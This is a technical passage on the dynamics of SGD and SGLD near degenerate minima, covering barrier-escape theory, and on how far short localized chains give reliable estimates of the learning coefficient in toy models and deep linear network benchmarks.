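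Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derive how SGD moves along the minima for any noise covariance. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface and that the loss has positive curvature in every direction across it. For a learning rate η, the position across the surface settles within about 1/η steps. Its fluctuations then push the parameters along the surface at a speed of order η² per step, so they move a noticeable distance after about 1/η² steps. The paper proves that the whole path converges to a diffusion on the surface as η goes to zero, which Larsson's theorem does not show.

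With isotropic noise, the limit is Brownian motion on the surface plus a drift down the gradient of log|H|, where |H| is the product of the positive Hessian eigenvalues. Their corollary gives the coefficient of this drift as 1/2, but their general formula gives 1/4, which matches the Bessel drift for w1²w2². The two theories therefore agree about Langevin dynamics on a smooth valley with quadratic walls.

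The covariance of label noise is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise vanishes along the valley and, unlike Langevin noise, causes no Brownian motion there. The remaining motion is a deterministic drift that lowers the trace of the Hessian. In the model y = w1w2x + ξ, the trace is w1² on the axis w2 = 0 and the drift is proportional to w1, so the drift also leads to the crossing but weakens as w1 shrinks. SGD therefore only approaches the crossing exponentially, whereas the Langevin diffusion reaches it in finite time.

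An SGLD chain feels both drifts. Near the axis w2 = 0 in this model, the slow coordinate follows

dw1 ≈ −[1/(2w1) + ε(nβ)²w1/(8b)] dt + dB_t.

With a million data points, ε = 10⁻⁶ and b = 500, the second term in the bracket is 1.31w1. At w1 = 1 the total drift is 3.6 times as strong as with full gradients, and the median time to the crossing falls from about 720,000 steps to 405,000. Within about 0.6 of the crossing, the injected noise causes most of the drift. Minibatch noise inflates the estimate in the chain's original neighbourhood and also shortens the period in which the chain samples that neighbourhood.

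None of this covers the crossing itself, where the number of positive Hessian eigenvalues drops from 1 to 0 and the theorem of Li, Wang and Arora no longer applies. At a crossing, the loss is non-convex and the noise covariance is very degenerate, and Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) remark in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that almost nothing is known about the density equation for SGD in either case.

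### Where SGD gets stuck

Label noise also vanishes across a valley whose walls are quartic or flatter, because the Hessian is zero there. Corlouer (2024) tested the consequences in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, using models with one or two parameters. The models were linear in a normally distributed input and polynomial in the parameters, with normal noise on the labels.

Two of the experiments used a line of minima with one point more degenerate than the rest. In one of them, the loss rose quadratically away from the line. SGD trajectories that started at random places moved toward the degenerate point. Corlouer describes a zigzag in which a batch pushes the parameters off the line, where the gradient has a component toward the point. The trajectories slowed substantially as they approached the point and did not reach it during the run, as expected if the drift weakens near it. Their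 distribution qualitatively resembled the Bayesian posterior but did not match it. Corlouer conjectures that both concentrate on the point in the limit of infinite time.

In the other experiment, the loss was degenerate in both directions along the whole line. SGD trajectories stopped close to the line, and their distance from the most degenerate point stayed constant. The posterior concentrated around that point as the number of samples grew, but the trajectories remained spread along the line. Corlouer attributes this to the noise, showing that its covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point of these models.

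Langevin dynamics does not get stuck in this way. For w1⁶w2⁴, the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from the valley w2 = 0, and Larsson's formula gives a drift of −3/(4w1) toward the crossing. The injected noise has the same variance everywhere, so w2 keeps fluctuating and w1 keeps moving. SGLD behaves the same way, and because its minibatch noise fades near such a valley, it is closer to the Langevin diffusion there than near a sharp minimum. An experiment in which SGD stays in its stratum is therefore not evidence that an SGLD chain would stay there.

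The toy models do not show how often SGD gets stuck in a network, where some directions across the valley are normally sharp. Corlouer also points out that networks are nonlinear in their inputs and that large language models do not usually train to convergence.

### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer a model for whole networks. They treat the low-loss parameters as the pores of a porous material and late SGD as a particle diffusing through them. In such a material the distance from the start can grow more slowly than the square root of time. The model describes this with a diffusion equation that has a memory of past motion, and it sets

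distance ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)),

where the spectral dimension d_s describes how fast the diffusion reaches new volume.

If a steady state exists, its density is proportional to exp(−ηL_n/D), where η is the learning rate and D = ℓ^(2−2λ/d_s) is the diffusion coefficient at a chosen length scale ℓ. Up to the prior, this is a posterior at a different temperature, which depends on λ. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version keeps the condition "if it exists" and limits the claim to unmodified SGD.

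In a region where D is constant, this density has the same form as the stationary density of a Langevin diffusion. The result does not describe drift between strata, because constant D means constant λ. The porous-medium model also predicts slower spreading than a Bessel process, in which distances scale as √t, as in Brownian motion.

The argument for describing SGD noise with a single number D is weak. The noise has a different variance in each direction, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that its covariance is proportional to the Hessian. They then show that the covariance comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity if the learning rate is small or the batch large. But this happens because the whole covariance shrinks to zero, and the ratios between its eigenvalues do not change. In the work of Li, Wang and Arora, those ratios distinguish label-noise SGD from Langevin dynamics.

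The experiments support slow spreading. Fits to three small language models and three vision models gave exponents between 0.001 and 0.49, all with r² of at least 0.98. For ResNet18 the exponent was 0.004, so the distance grew by about 3% between the first step and the 2,000th. The experiments are a much weaker test of the role of λ, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker compute d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ. Their prediction that d_s is at most λ therefore only requires an exponent of at most 1/2, whatever λ is.

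They also compared SGD with the posterior directly. They trained 500 copies of a small ReLU network on a two-class toy dataset of 512 points, clustered the solutions, and used SGLD to estimate the posterior probability of each cluster. The SGD solutions tended to have low estimated λ. After the temperature change, the SGD distribution almost matched the SGLD one, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

Two choices make this agreement less convincing. The researchers selected ℓ by checking which values brought the theoretical distribution close to the observed SGD distribution, and they started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest estimated λ. The chains ran for about 10,000 steps at a step size of 10⁻⁵, a simulated time of 0.1, in which a freely diffusing weight moves by about 0.3. If that time is too short for the chains to move between clusters, the SGLD probabilities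 partly reflect where the chains started.

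## Escape over barriers and local equilibrium

A chain can leave its region by drifting along a valley at constant loss, or by climbing through parameters with a higher loss and coming down in another basin. For more than a century, chemists and physicists have studied how long such a crossing takes, because the same mathematics describes a molecule that needs energy to react.

### The Arrhenius and Eyring–Kramers laws

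Let x be a local minimum of the loss L, and y another one. Every path from x to y has a highest point, and the path whose highest point is lowest crosses a saddle z. The barrier is ΔL = L(z) − L(x). Without the Gaussian term, the Arrhenius law gives the mean time τ that the Langevin diffusion needs to get from x to y:

E[τ] ≈ C exp(nβΔL).

The diffusion escapes only when an unusual run of noise pushes it uphill against the drift. Each attempt succeeds with probability about exp(−nβΔL), and after a failure the diffusion falls back and starts afresh. Escape times are therefore close to exponentially distributed, as Berglund (2011) explains in *Kramers' law*, a review of the proofs.

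The Eyring–Kramers law supplies the prefactor. In the time scale of the diffusion defined at the start, it is

C = (4π / (nβ|h_1|)) × √(|det H(z)| / det H(x)),

where H(x) and H(z) are the Hessians of the loss at the minimum and the saddle, and h_1 is the one negative eigenvalue of H(z). Low curvature at the minimum means a roomy basin and a later exit. Low curvature across the path at the saddle means a wide pass and an earlier exit. The formula dates from the 1930s, but a full proof came only in 2004, from Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein. It holds in the limit of large nβ.

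With three or more basins, the mean time to reach a particular one can be much longer than the typical time. Berglund describes a landscape where the diffusion nearly always goes directly from a shallow basin to the deepest one, but in rare cases falls into a third basin and stays there so long that these detours dominate the mean. For LLC estimation, the relevant time is the first exit time from the starting basin.

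### Escape times for 5,000 data points

With n = 5,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ is 587. If every curvature at the minimum and the saddle has absolute value 1, the determinants cancel and C = 4π/(nβ) ≈ 0.021. The table compares this with the untempered posterior, where β = 1.

| Barrier ΔL | Exponent, β = 1 | Mean time, β = 1 | Exponent, β = 1/log n | Mean time, β = 1/log n | Steps at ε = 5×10⁻⁵, β = 1/log n |
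|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.3×10¹⁹ | 5.9 | 7.6 | 150,000 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 9×10¹⁰⁵ | 29 | 1.2×10¹¹ | 2.4×10¹⁵ |

Tempering divides the exponent by log n, here 8.5. This turns a barrier of 0.01 from one that no chain will ever cross into one that a run of 10,000 steps crosses with a probability of about 6%. A barrier of 0.05 remains out of reach. (At an exponent of 6, the Eyring–Kramers law gives little more than the order of magnitude.)

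More data raises the exponent again, because nβ grows almost in proportion to n. At a million data points, a barrier of 0.01 has an exponent of 724, and the chain could cross only barriers of around 0.0001 in a similar time. Minibatch noise has the opposite effect because it acts like extra temperature in the sharp directions. A formula for isotropic noise does not account for this.

The chain may not escape immediately even when its typical excess loss is higher than the barrier. For λ = 8.5, the mean excess loss at equilibrium is 8.5/587 = 0.0145, above the barrier of 0.01. But this excess is spread over 17 quadratic directions, and the chain crosses the saddle only when enough of it falls in the direction that leads there.

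### When a Hessian determinant vanishes

A zero eigenvalue makes the prefactor meaningless. If the minimum is degenerate, det H(x) is zero and the predicted escape time is infinite. The predicted time is also infinite if the loss is flat along the path at the saddle, so that h_1 = 0. If the loss is instead flat in a direction across the pass, det H(z) is zero and the predicted time is zero.

The correct prefactor comes from Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*. Their starting point is a formula that expresses the mean escape time as a ratio. The numerator is the mass of the basin, essentially the integral of exp(−nβL) over it. The denominator is the capacity of the pass, a term from electrostatics that here measures how easily the diffusion gets through. Near the saddle, write the loss as −u_1 along the path and u_2 in the flat directions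 across it, plus quadratic terms. The capacity is then proportional to

∫ exp(−nβu_2) / ∫ exp(−nβu_1).

For quadratic functions, these integrals give the square roots in the Eyring–Kramers law. For quartic ones they have other values, but they stay finite.

| Place where one direction is quartic | Prefactor scales like | Escape time at nβ = 587, relative to the quadratic case |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (nβ)^(−1) | 1 |
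| Saddle, along the path | (nβ)^(−3/4) | 3.6 |
| Saddle, across the pass | (nβ)^(−5/4) | 0.28 |
| Minimum | (nβ)^(−3/4) | 3.6 |

The last column compares w⁴ with w²/2. If the path is even flatter at the saddle, such as −w^(2p), the escape time is multiplied by a factor of order (nβ)^((p−1)/(2p)), which approaches √(nβ) as p grows. The quartic formula can apply even when the saddle is not exactly degenerate. With a quartic term of coefficient 1, it applies once the curvature across the pass falls below about √(2/(nβ)), or 0.06 here.

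Berglund and Gentz concentrate on saddles because flat minima are the easy part: only the mass of the basin changes. This suggests a connection with the coefficient itself. By the volume law, the mass of a basin with coefficient λ and multiplicity m is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ)(log nβ)^(m−1). With an ordinary saddle, the escape time should therefore scale like

(nβ)^(d/2 − λ − 1) (log nβ)^(m−1) exp(nβΔL).

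This is a heuristic, since the proofs treat isolated minima. It predicts that a chain takes longer to leave a more degenerate minimum over the same barrier. Ten directions that are quartic at the minimum and quadratic at the saddle would multiply the escape time by about 330,000, as much as raising the barrier by 0.022. But in a network, many flat directions come from symmetries that also hold at the saddle. The saddle is then as wide as the basin in those directions, so their factors cancel.

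### Theorems about finding the global minimum

Most convergence theorems for SGLD on non-convex losses treat slow escape over barriers as the problem to overcome. In *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017) proved that SGLD reaches an approximate global minimum in finite time. They assume that the loss on each data point has a Lipschitz gradient and is dissipative, the two conditions discussed earlier in relation to divergence. The loss of a deep linear network does not have a Lipschitz gradient, and it is dissipative only because of the Gaussian term.

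The proof shows that the W₂ distance between SGLD and the Langevin diffusion grows at most linearly with simulated time, while the distance between the diffusion and its stationary distribution shrinks exponentially. One can therefore choose a time long enough for the diffusion to get close to its stationary distribution, then a step size small enough for SGLD to stay close to the diffusion until that time. Gradient noise adds a term to the bound that reducing the step size does not remove.

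The required time depends on the spectral gap (the inverse of the Poincaré constant) for the worst dataset. Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, note that this gap is in general exponentially small in both the dimension and the inverse temperature. The theorem then guarantees convergence only after exponentially many steps.

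One way around this is to bound the time until the chain first reaches a good region, rather than the time it takes to mix. *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Liang and Charikar, 2017) does this for a modified SGLD that rejects steps that are very long or leave a bounded region. The bound depends on the restricted Cheeger constant, which is the smallest ratio of posterior mass on the surface to posterior mass inside, over all sets of parameters outside the target region. The constant is small when one of these sets has a lot of mass inside but little on its surface. The number of steps is at most a polynomial divided by the fourth power of this constant, or by 1 if the constant is larger than 1.

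For smooth losses, SGLD can reach an approximate local minimum, where the gradient is small and no Hessian eigenvalue is strongly negative, in polynomial time. *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Du and Tong, 2019) tightened the hitting-time bounds, in some cases removing the dependence on dimension for points with a small gradient.

Changing the loss by at most 1/(nβ) everywhere changes the Cheeger constant by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, so basins no deeper than 1/(nβ) do little to delay the chain. At nβ = 587, this depth is 0.0017, and an LLC estimate averages over basins this shallow.

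Other methods avoid the barriers by starting at a high temperature and cooling. Son (2026), in *Rapid Convergence of Langevin AIS for Multimodal Distributions on R^d*, proves that one such method, which reweights its samples after each cooling step, needs computation that grows only as the square of the inverse temperature, up to logarithmic factors. Plain Langevin sampling needs exponentially more. The theorem assumes non-degenerate critical points and basins of comparable mass.

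All of these results are meant to make the chain's distribution independent of its starting point, but an LLC chain has to stay near the minimum where it started. If it moved from a local minimum to a lower, global one, the estimator would subtract the loss at the old minimum from the loss at the new one, and the result would not be the coefficient of either.

### Theorems about staying near a local minimum

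Tzen and colleagues prove the kind of result needed for a local measurement. They consider ULA with full gradients near a minimum whose Hessian eigenvalues are all at least a > 0. If the chain starts at some distance from the minimum, then with high probability at least one of two things happens. Either the chain is outside a small neighbourhood of the minimum at some moment before a short recurrence time, or it is inside by then and stays there until an escape time that can be exponentially long. A chain that starts well inside the neighbourhood, as an LLC chain does, stays there. This behaviour is called metastability.

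The proof treats the gradient as linear near the minimum. The chain is then close to the Gaussian process of the quadratic example, and the proof bounds both the fluctuations of that process and the effect of the nonlinear remainder. This approach limits the theorem in two ways when a is small:

- The recurrence time is proportional to 1/a, so it is infinite at a degenerate minimum.
- The neighbourhood must be small enough for the linear approximation, with a radius of order a², but large enough to hold the samples. Together these conditions require nβ to be at least of order d/a⁴.

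The constants are also large. In the continuous-time version, if a and the Lipschitz constants of the gradient and the Hessian are all 1, nβ must exceed about 8,000 times the sum of d and a logarithmic term. A million data points are then enough for fewer than nine parameters. For the discrete chain, the permitted step size is also inversely proportional to the escape time, so at a fixed ε the guarantee covers a simulated time of at most order 1/ε, however high the barrier.

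LLC estimation needs the chain to equilibrate within the neighbourhood as well as stay in it. A chain that never moved from w* would stay without equilibrating. A suitable theorem would specify a region around w* and show, for degenerate minima, that the mean loss settles to its equilibrium value within the region in a time t_in much shorter than the simulated time εk of the run, and that εk is much shorter than the mean exit time t_out.

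For an isolated quartic minimum, t_in is short enough relative to t_out for local equilibrium. At nβ = 587, the rescaling law gives t_in ≈ 0.009 for the loss w⁴, and the corrected Eyring–Kramers law gives t_out ≈ 27 for a barrier of 0.01 with curvature 1 at the saddle. A run lasting 100 t_in would have only a 3% chance of escape. The obstacle in this case is the proof technique. When the minima form a valley, t_out must also account for exits by drift at constant loss, which no barrier delays.

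How small the chance of escape must be depends on how far the loss then falls. Suppose that the chain escapes into a basin with coefficient λ′ whose minimum is lower by Δ. After it has settled there, each reading has the mean

λ′ − nβΔ

instead of λ. If the estimate uses only the end of the run, its expected value shifts by about εk/t_out times the difference. With λ′ close to λ and Δ = 0.05, an escape probability of 6% lowers the expected estimate by almost 2.

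### Slides to lower loss in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in a very small network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them with the function ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Only one feature is active in each data point. At the critical points that matter, the columns of W form a regular polygon with one corner for each feature the network represents, so the 4-gon, 5-gon and 6-gon represent four, five and six features. A 4-gon can also have inactive corners, whose large negative biases keep their outputs at zero. A feature without a corner can have a positive bias, marked with a plus, so that the network always outputs a small constant for it.

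Chen and colleagues wanted to follow λ̂ while stochastic gradient descent moved from one critical point to the next. They used full gradients, ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps throughout. At critical points with a high loss, some estimates were negative, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. The loss traces showed chains dropping to a state with lower loss.

A second set of estimates came from chains started at the known critical points, with 5,000 data points, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps. Ten chains ran from each point, and a chain was discarded if more than 5% of its samples had a lower loss than the critical point. The step size was chosen by hand for each group of three critical points so that most chains were kept.

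The three estimates in each 4-gon row of the table are for zero, one and two positive biases. The 4-gon losses follow from the paper's loss formula. The last column is the distance √(εk) that a freely diffusing weight moves during the run.

| Starting point | Loss | Estimates | Step size ε | √(εk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon, four inactive corners | 0.32–0.33 | 0.00, 0.54, 1.00 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.07 |
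| 4-gon, three inactive | 0.26–0.28 | 1.02, 1.62, 1.90 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 |
| 4-gon, two inactive | 0.21–0.22 | 1.69, 2.10, 2.60 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 |
| 4-gon, one inactive | 0.15–0.17 | 2.99, 3.39, 4.10 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.22 |
| 4-gon, none inactive | 0.10–0.11 | 5.30, 5.76, 6.20 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.32 |
| 5-gon, 5⁺-gon, 6-gon | 0.069, 0.062, 0.048 | 7.71, 9.91, 9.03 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.71 |

The exact coefficients for the last row are 7 for the 5-gon and 8.5 for the other two. The estimates are 6% to 17% too high. Chen and colleagues do not know the theoretical values for the 4-gons with six features.

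The formula λ′ − nβΔ gives the size of the negative readings. Reactivating one corner of a 4-gon lowers the loss by 1/18 (0.056). With 5,000 data points, this subtracts 33 from every later reading, far more than the 4-gons' coefficients can offset. A smaller drop in loss gives a wrong estimate that looks plausible. From the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, the loss falls by 0.0069, so the reading settles at 8.5 − 4.1 = 4.4. The estimate goes down even though the chain has moved to a state with a higher coefficient.

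### Slides without a barrier

Chen and colleagues attribute the slides to badly chosen step sizes. The loss formula suggests another cause, because at least some of these slides cross no barrier. At the 5-gon, the network does not represent the sixth feature. If that feature's column in W is zero, the loss does not depend on its bias b₆ as long as b₆ is negative. For positive b₆ the loss changes by b₆² − b₆/6, so it begins to fall as soon as b₆ passes zero. The chain only has to diffuse across this plateau to its edge at b₆ = 0. Inactive corners also lie on a plateau with a downhill edge.

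A search of this kind depends on the simulated time εk. If b₆ starts at −0.3 and diffuses freely, its probability of reaching zero during the run is about 67% with the settings in the last row of the table and about 2 in 100,000 with those in the first row. All the tuned step sizes are far below the stability limit, since εnβ times the curvature of 2 in the bias direction is at most 0.06, so lowering ε while keeping 10,000 steps mainly shortened the simulated time. Chen and colleagues add that smaller step sizes require more steps, but a chain with enough extra steps to cover the same simulated time would find the edge about as often.

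Shorter runs also leave more directions out of equilibrium. Directions with a curvature below about 0.34 do not settle in the first row, compared with 0.0034 in the last. The hundredfold increase in simulated time may therefore explain part of the rise in the estimates down the table. Comparisons within a row are safer. In the 4-gon rows, each positive bias adds about ½ on average, the contribution of one quadratic direction. From the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, the exact coefficient rises by 1.5 because the two weights in the sixth feature's column are no longer free either. The estimate rises by 2.2.

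The uniform settings avoid this confusion but introduce another. Chen and colleagues argue that the negative estimates still rank the critical points correctly, with lower values for more degenerate ones. However, a chain that starts at a higher loss can fall further, and this descent alone would produce lower estimates at higher losses even if every critical point had the same λ. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that the coefficient rises as the loss falls during training.

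### What the 5% rule selects

Discarding the chains that slid changes what the average measures, because the remaining chains sample the quasi-stationary distribution from the discussion of divergence. That distribution is a reasonable local target as long as few chains leave. If many leave, the survivors are the ones that happened to move away from the edge or hardly moved at all. Chen and colleagues report standard deviations across the surviving chains, which leave out the variation removed by discarding the others, and their table does not list how many chains survived.

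The rule also removes chains only for low losses, which pushes the average up. All three errors in the last row of the table are in the same direction. But the dataset alone causes a random error of around 8% at λ = 8.5, so we cannot tell from these three values how large the effect is.

The test misses some slides. A chain that starts at the 5-gon and settles at the 5⁺-gon has a mean loss above its starting loss, because its typical excess loss of 0.0145 is larger than the 0.0069 fall between the two. Only about 4% of its samples lie below the starting loss, so the rule would usually keep the chain even though its estimate is 4.4 instead of 7. Large falls are easy to detect but can occur late in the run. A chain that reactivates a corner for the last 4% of its samples also passes, and those samples lower its estimate by about 1.3, which is more than several of the estimates in the first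 two rows.

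## Do short localized chains measure the learning coefficient?

In the toy model of superposition, simulated time changed along with the starting point, so the estimates could reflect either the landscape or the sampler's settings. The same doubt applies to LLC estimates in general. The equilibrium reading is that the chain samples the posterior near w* well enough for its mean loss to give λ. The dynamics reading is that the estimate mostly reflects step size, run length and curvature, and agrees with known values because of tuning or cancelling errors.

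### What each reading predicts

A chain that starts at a minimum first spreads like free Brownian motion. Its mean excess loss then grows at the rate ½ tr H per unit of simulated time, where tr H is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Until the first directions settle, the estimate after k steps is

λ̂ ≈ ½ nβ εk tr H.

This number grows linearly with k and measures total curvature, not λ. The table compares a settled chain with one that is still spreading.

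| Change | Settled chain | Chain that has not settled |
|---|---|---|
| More steps k | No change | Estimate rises, linearly at first |
| Larger ε, same k | Plateau, then a rise from step-size and minibatch errors | Estimate rises in proportion to ε |
| Half of ε, twice k | Step-size and minibatch errors halve | Almost no change |
| Larger γ | Estimate falls as γ nears nβ times the soft curvatures | No change until γ reaches about 1/(εk) |
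| Larger β | Little change if the volume law has reached its limit | Estimate rises in proportion to β |

Real chains fall between the two columns because sharp directions settle long before soft ones. If the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of k adds the same amount to the estimate. Over the last tenth of a run, the estimate then rises by only 15% of that amount, which minibatch noise can easily hide.

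Insensitivity to γ is also weak evidence that a chain's soft directions have settled. With εk = 0.001, raising γ from 1 to 100 would hardly change the chain, whether or not they had settled.

### Deep linear networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks are the main test case because Aoyagi (2024) derived a formula for their global learning coefficient, the smallest λ among the global minima. Lau and colleagues drew random networks in six size classes. They reduced each weight matrix to a random rank with probability ½ and used the network's own outputs as labels.

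| Parameters | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | εk | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.005 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.0025 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.001 | 93 |
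| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.001 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values across all six classes, both at the true parameters and at parameters that SGD had found after 50,000 steps. This is the best evidence for the equilibrium reading, because a number that depended only on the settings would be unlikely to follow λ over several orders of magnitude.

The comparison is inexact, however, because the true parameters were random global minima, and the formula gives only a lower bound on their λ, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out. For example, in a network of N layers with equal widths d, one layer might have rank d/4 and the others full rank. Small changes in that one layer can then move all d² entries of the matrix product independently, so λ = d²/2. With ten layers, Aoyagi's minimum for the same target is 0.373d², so an estimate that matched it would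 be 25% too low. With two layers, it would be 14% too low.

Lau and colleagues do not expect λ to differ much among the global minima, but they are not certain. They chose the sampler settings by rules drawn largely from their own experience with deep linear networks, so success on those networks is only limited evidence that the rules work elsewhere.

The scale of the weights is unclear too. The paper describes weight matrices with standard normal entries, but with ten layers of width 1,000 this would make the curvature larger than 10²⁰. At ε = 2×10⁻⁸, the chain becomes unstable at a curvature of about 2,800, so the networks used in the experiments must have had much smaller weights. Without knowing the scale, we can't calculate in which directions the chain had time to equilibrate.

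### Special and generic minima

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark with exact values of the learning coefficient λ at each starting point and 100 learning problems in each size class. It uses equal widths, a million data points, b = 500 and γ = 1. It runs one chain of 50,000 steps per network and discards 90% of the steps as burn-in.

The benchmark relies on a symmetry. Changing the basis between layers turns one parameter into another with the same λ, and two parameters are related in this way exactly when all their partial products W_j···W_i have the same ranks. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore start from matrices of zeros and ones with chosen ranks, then apply random changes of basis that stretch or shrink any direction by a factor of at most e^(1/2). This yields two kinds of minima:

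- At special minima, every layer has the same rank r as the target, drawn between 0 and d/2. These are the most degenerate minima, and their λ comes from Aoyagi's formula. The networks have about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.
- At generic minima, the layers have random ranks. Finding λ requires a series of integer optimization problems, which become infeasible in large networks, so these networks have two to five layers with widths from 5 to 50.

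The comparison covered five samplers: plain SGLD, its RMSProp and Adam versions, and two methods with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. At special minima in the 10-million-parameter class, every sampler had a mean error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters and less clear at 100,000.

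The dynamics reading predicts the narrow range for SGLD, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The number of steps was fixed, so each reduction in ε also shortened the simulated time. A sweep with εk held constant would separate the effect of step size from that of simulated time.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested each sampler at both kinds of minima in the small networks, using the step size that gave it the best average accuracy. SGLD was accurate at generic minima, but at special ones its estimates were too low and varied more. The RMSProp and Adam versions gave estimates that were systematically too high at generic minima, which the paper leaves unexplained. SGHMC and SGNHT did best over both kinds. These errors remained even though Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step sizes using the true λ, which is unavailable for a real network.

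The missing correction term in preconditioned SGLD may explain the overestimate. If the preconditioner follows the chain's position perfectly in a slow quadratic direction without label noise, the stationary density gains a factor |w|, and the direction contributes 1 instead of ½ to the estimate. This error would raise the estimates at both kinds of minima. Together with a separate error that lowers estimates only at special minima, it would explain the results of both SGLD and RMSProp. No published experiment tests this combination of errors.

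The benchmark also seems to have had almost no label noise. Its equations include noise of variance σ² in each output, and the published estimator takes its baseline loss from the first minibatch. In a network of width 20, this would cause a random error of about 20,000σ² in an estimate of, for example, 158. SGLD was accurate at generic minima, so if the code follows the published formula, σ² must have been below about 0.001. If so, neither deep linear network study tests how SGLD handles noisy labels.

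### Why the most degenerate minima might read low

For equal widths d and N layers, λ at a special minimum separates into two parts:

λ ≈ r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N).

(The exact formula adds at most N/16.) The first part comes from r(2d − r) quadratic directions, each contributing ½. The second part comes from the blocks of the weight matrices that are zero at the minimum. Each layer has one such block, D_i, of size (d − r) × (d − r). The loss depends on the product D_N···D_1, so it rises as the 2N-th power of the distance from the minimum when all the blocks grow together.

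For r = d/4 and N = 10, the quadratic part is 0.219d² and the flatter part is 0.155d², so the quadratic part is 59% of λ. Its average share over the benchmark's range of ranks is about 53% for ten layers. A chain that equilibrated only in the quadratic directions would therefore give an estimate of a little over half of λ. Unfinished mixing in the flatter directions would produce the kind of underestimate that SGLD showed.

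Large width works against this explanation. Suppose that the inputs have unit variance and that every entry of the blocks diffuses freely for a time t, which gives it variance t. Each multiplication by a block multiplies the mean squared length of a vector by (d − r)t, so the mean excess loss from the flatter part is

(d − r) × [(d − r)t]^N.

Setting nβ times this loss equal to the flatter part of λ gives the time at which free diffusion would bring that part to its full value. The calculation ignores couplings with the other blocks, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

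| Example, with r = d/4 | Time needed | Steps at ε = 2×10⁻⁸ | Steps at ε = 5×10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1,000, N = 10 | 0.0007 | 37,000 | 1,500 |
| d = 20, N = 4 | 0.006 | 300,000 | 12,000 |

In the wide network, the flatter part could reach its full value within 50,000 steps even at the smaller step size. The narrow network needs about eight times as much simulated time. Its size is typical of the networks in which Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic minima. Whether their chains were long enough in those networks depends on the step size, which the paper gives only in its plots.

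They found that raising the step size did not significantly improve SGLD's estimates at special minima, even though it gave the chains more simulated time. This counts against unfinished mixing as the whole cause. However, the larger steps also caused more numerical failures, and if the chains that spread furthest failed first, the surviving chains would still give low estimates. The mixing explanation remains untested. A direct test would record the product of the D blocks during the run and compare its size with the equilibrium value.

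In the ten-layer example, the estimate can also plateau at the wrong value. At half the required time, the flatter part has reached only 1/1,024 of its full value, while the quadratic directions settled long before. The estimate would stay at 59% of λ while the simulated time increased more than tenfold, so the chain would appear to have converged if ε or k were varied within this range.

A sampler that passed every test in the benchmark might still fail on other kinds of degeneracy. In deep linear networks, λ at a minimum is always half the codimension of the set of minima there (the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set). In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, so Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating. For example, the benchmark cannot reproduce the loss w1²w2⁴, whose minima have codimension 1 but whose λ is ¼ rather than ½ on the axis w2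 = 0.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables in a bounded number of steps. It would supply many highly degenerate cases for testing SGLD estimates, but none with the thousands of interacting directions of a network. The paper also notes that SGLD estimation has no convergence guarantee and that calibrating its settings without known values can take a lot of computation.

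### Rankings and a language model

Most users of LLC estimates care less about the absolute value than about whether λ rises or falls. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured how often each sampler correctly ordered pairs of networks by λ. In the larger models, the RMSProp and Adam versions ordered pairs correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. They also began to rank networks well at step sizes smaller than those needed for accurate estimates of λ.

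Ranking networks of such different sizes is fairly easy. In the 10-million-parameter class, the width varies by a factor of 4, so d² varies by a factor of 16, while λ/d² varies much less. Sorting the networks by width alone, with no sampling, would order about nine in ten pairs correctly. The trace of the Hessian also tends to increase with width and rank, so even a chain that has barely started to spread can rank many pairs correctly. Ranking checkpoints of a single network is harder because they have the same architecture and often similar values of λ.

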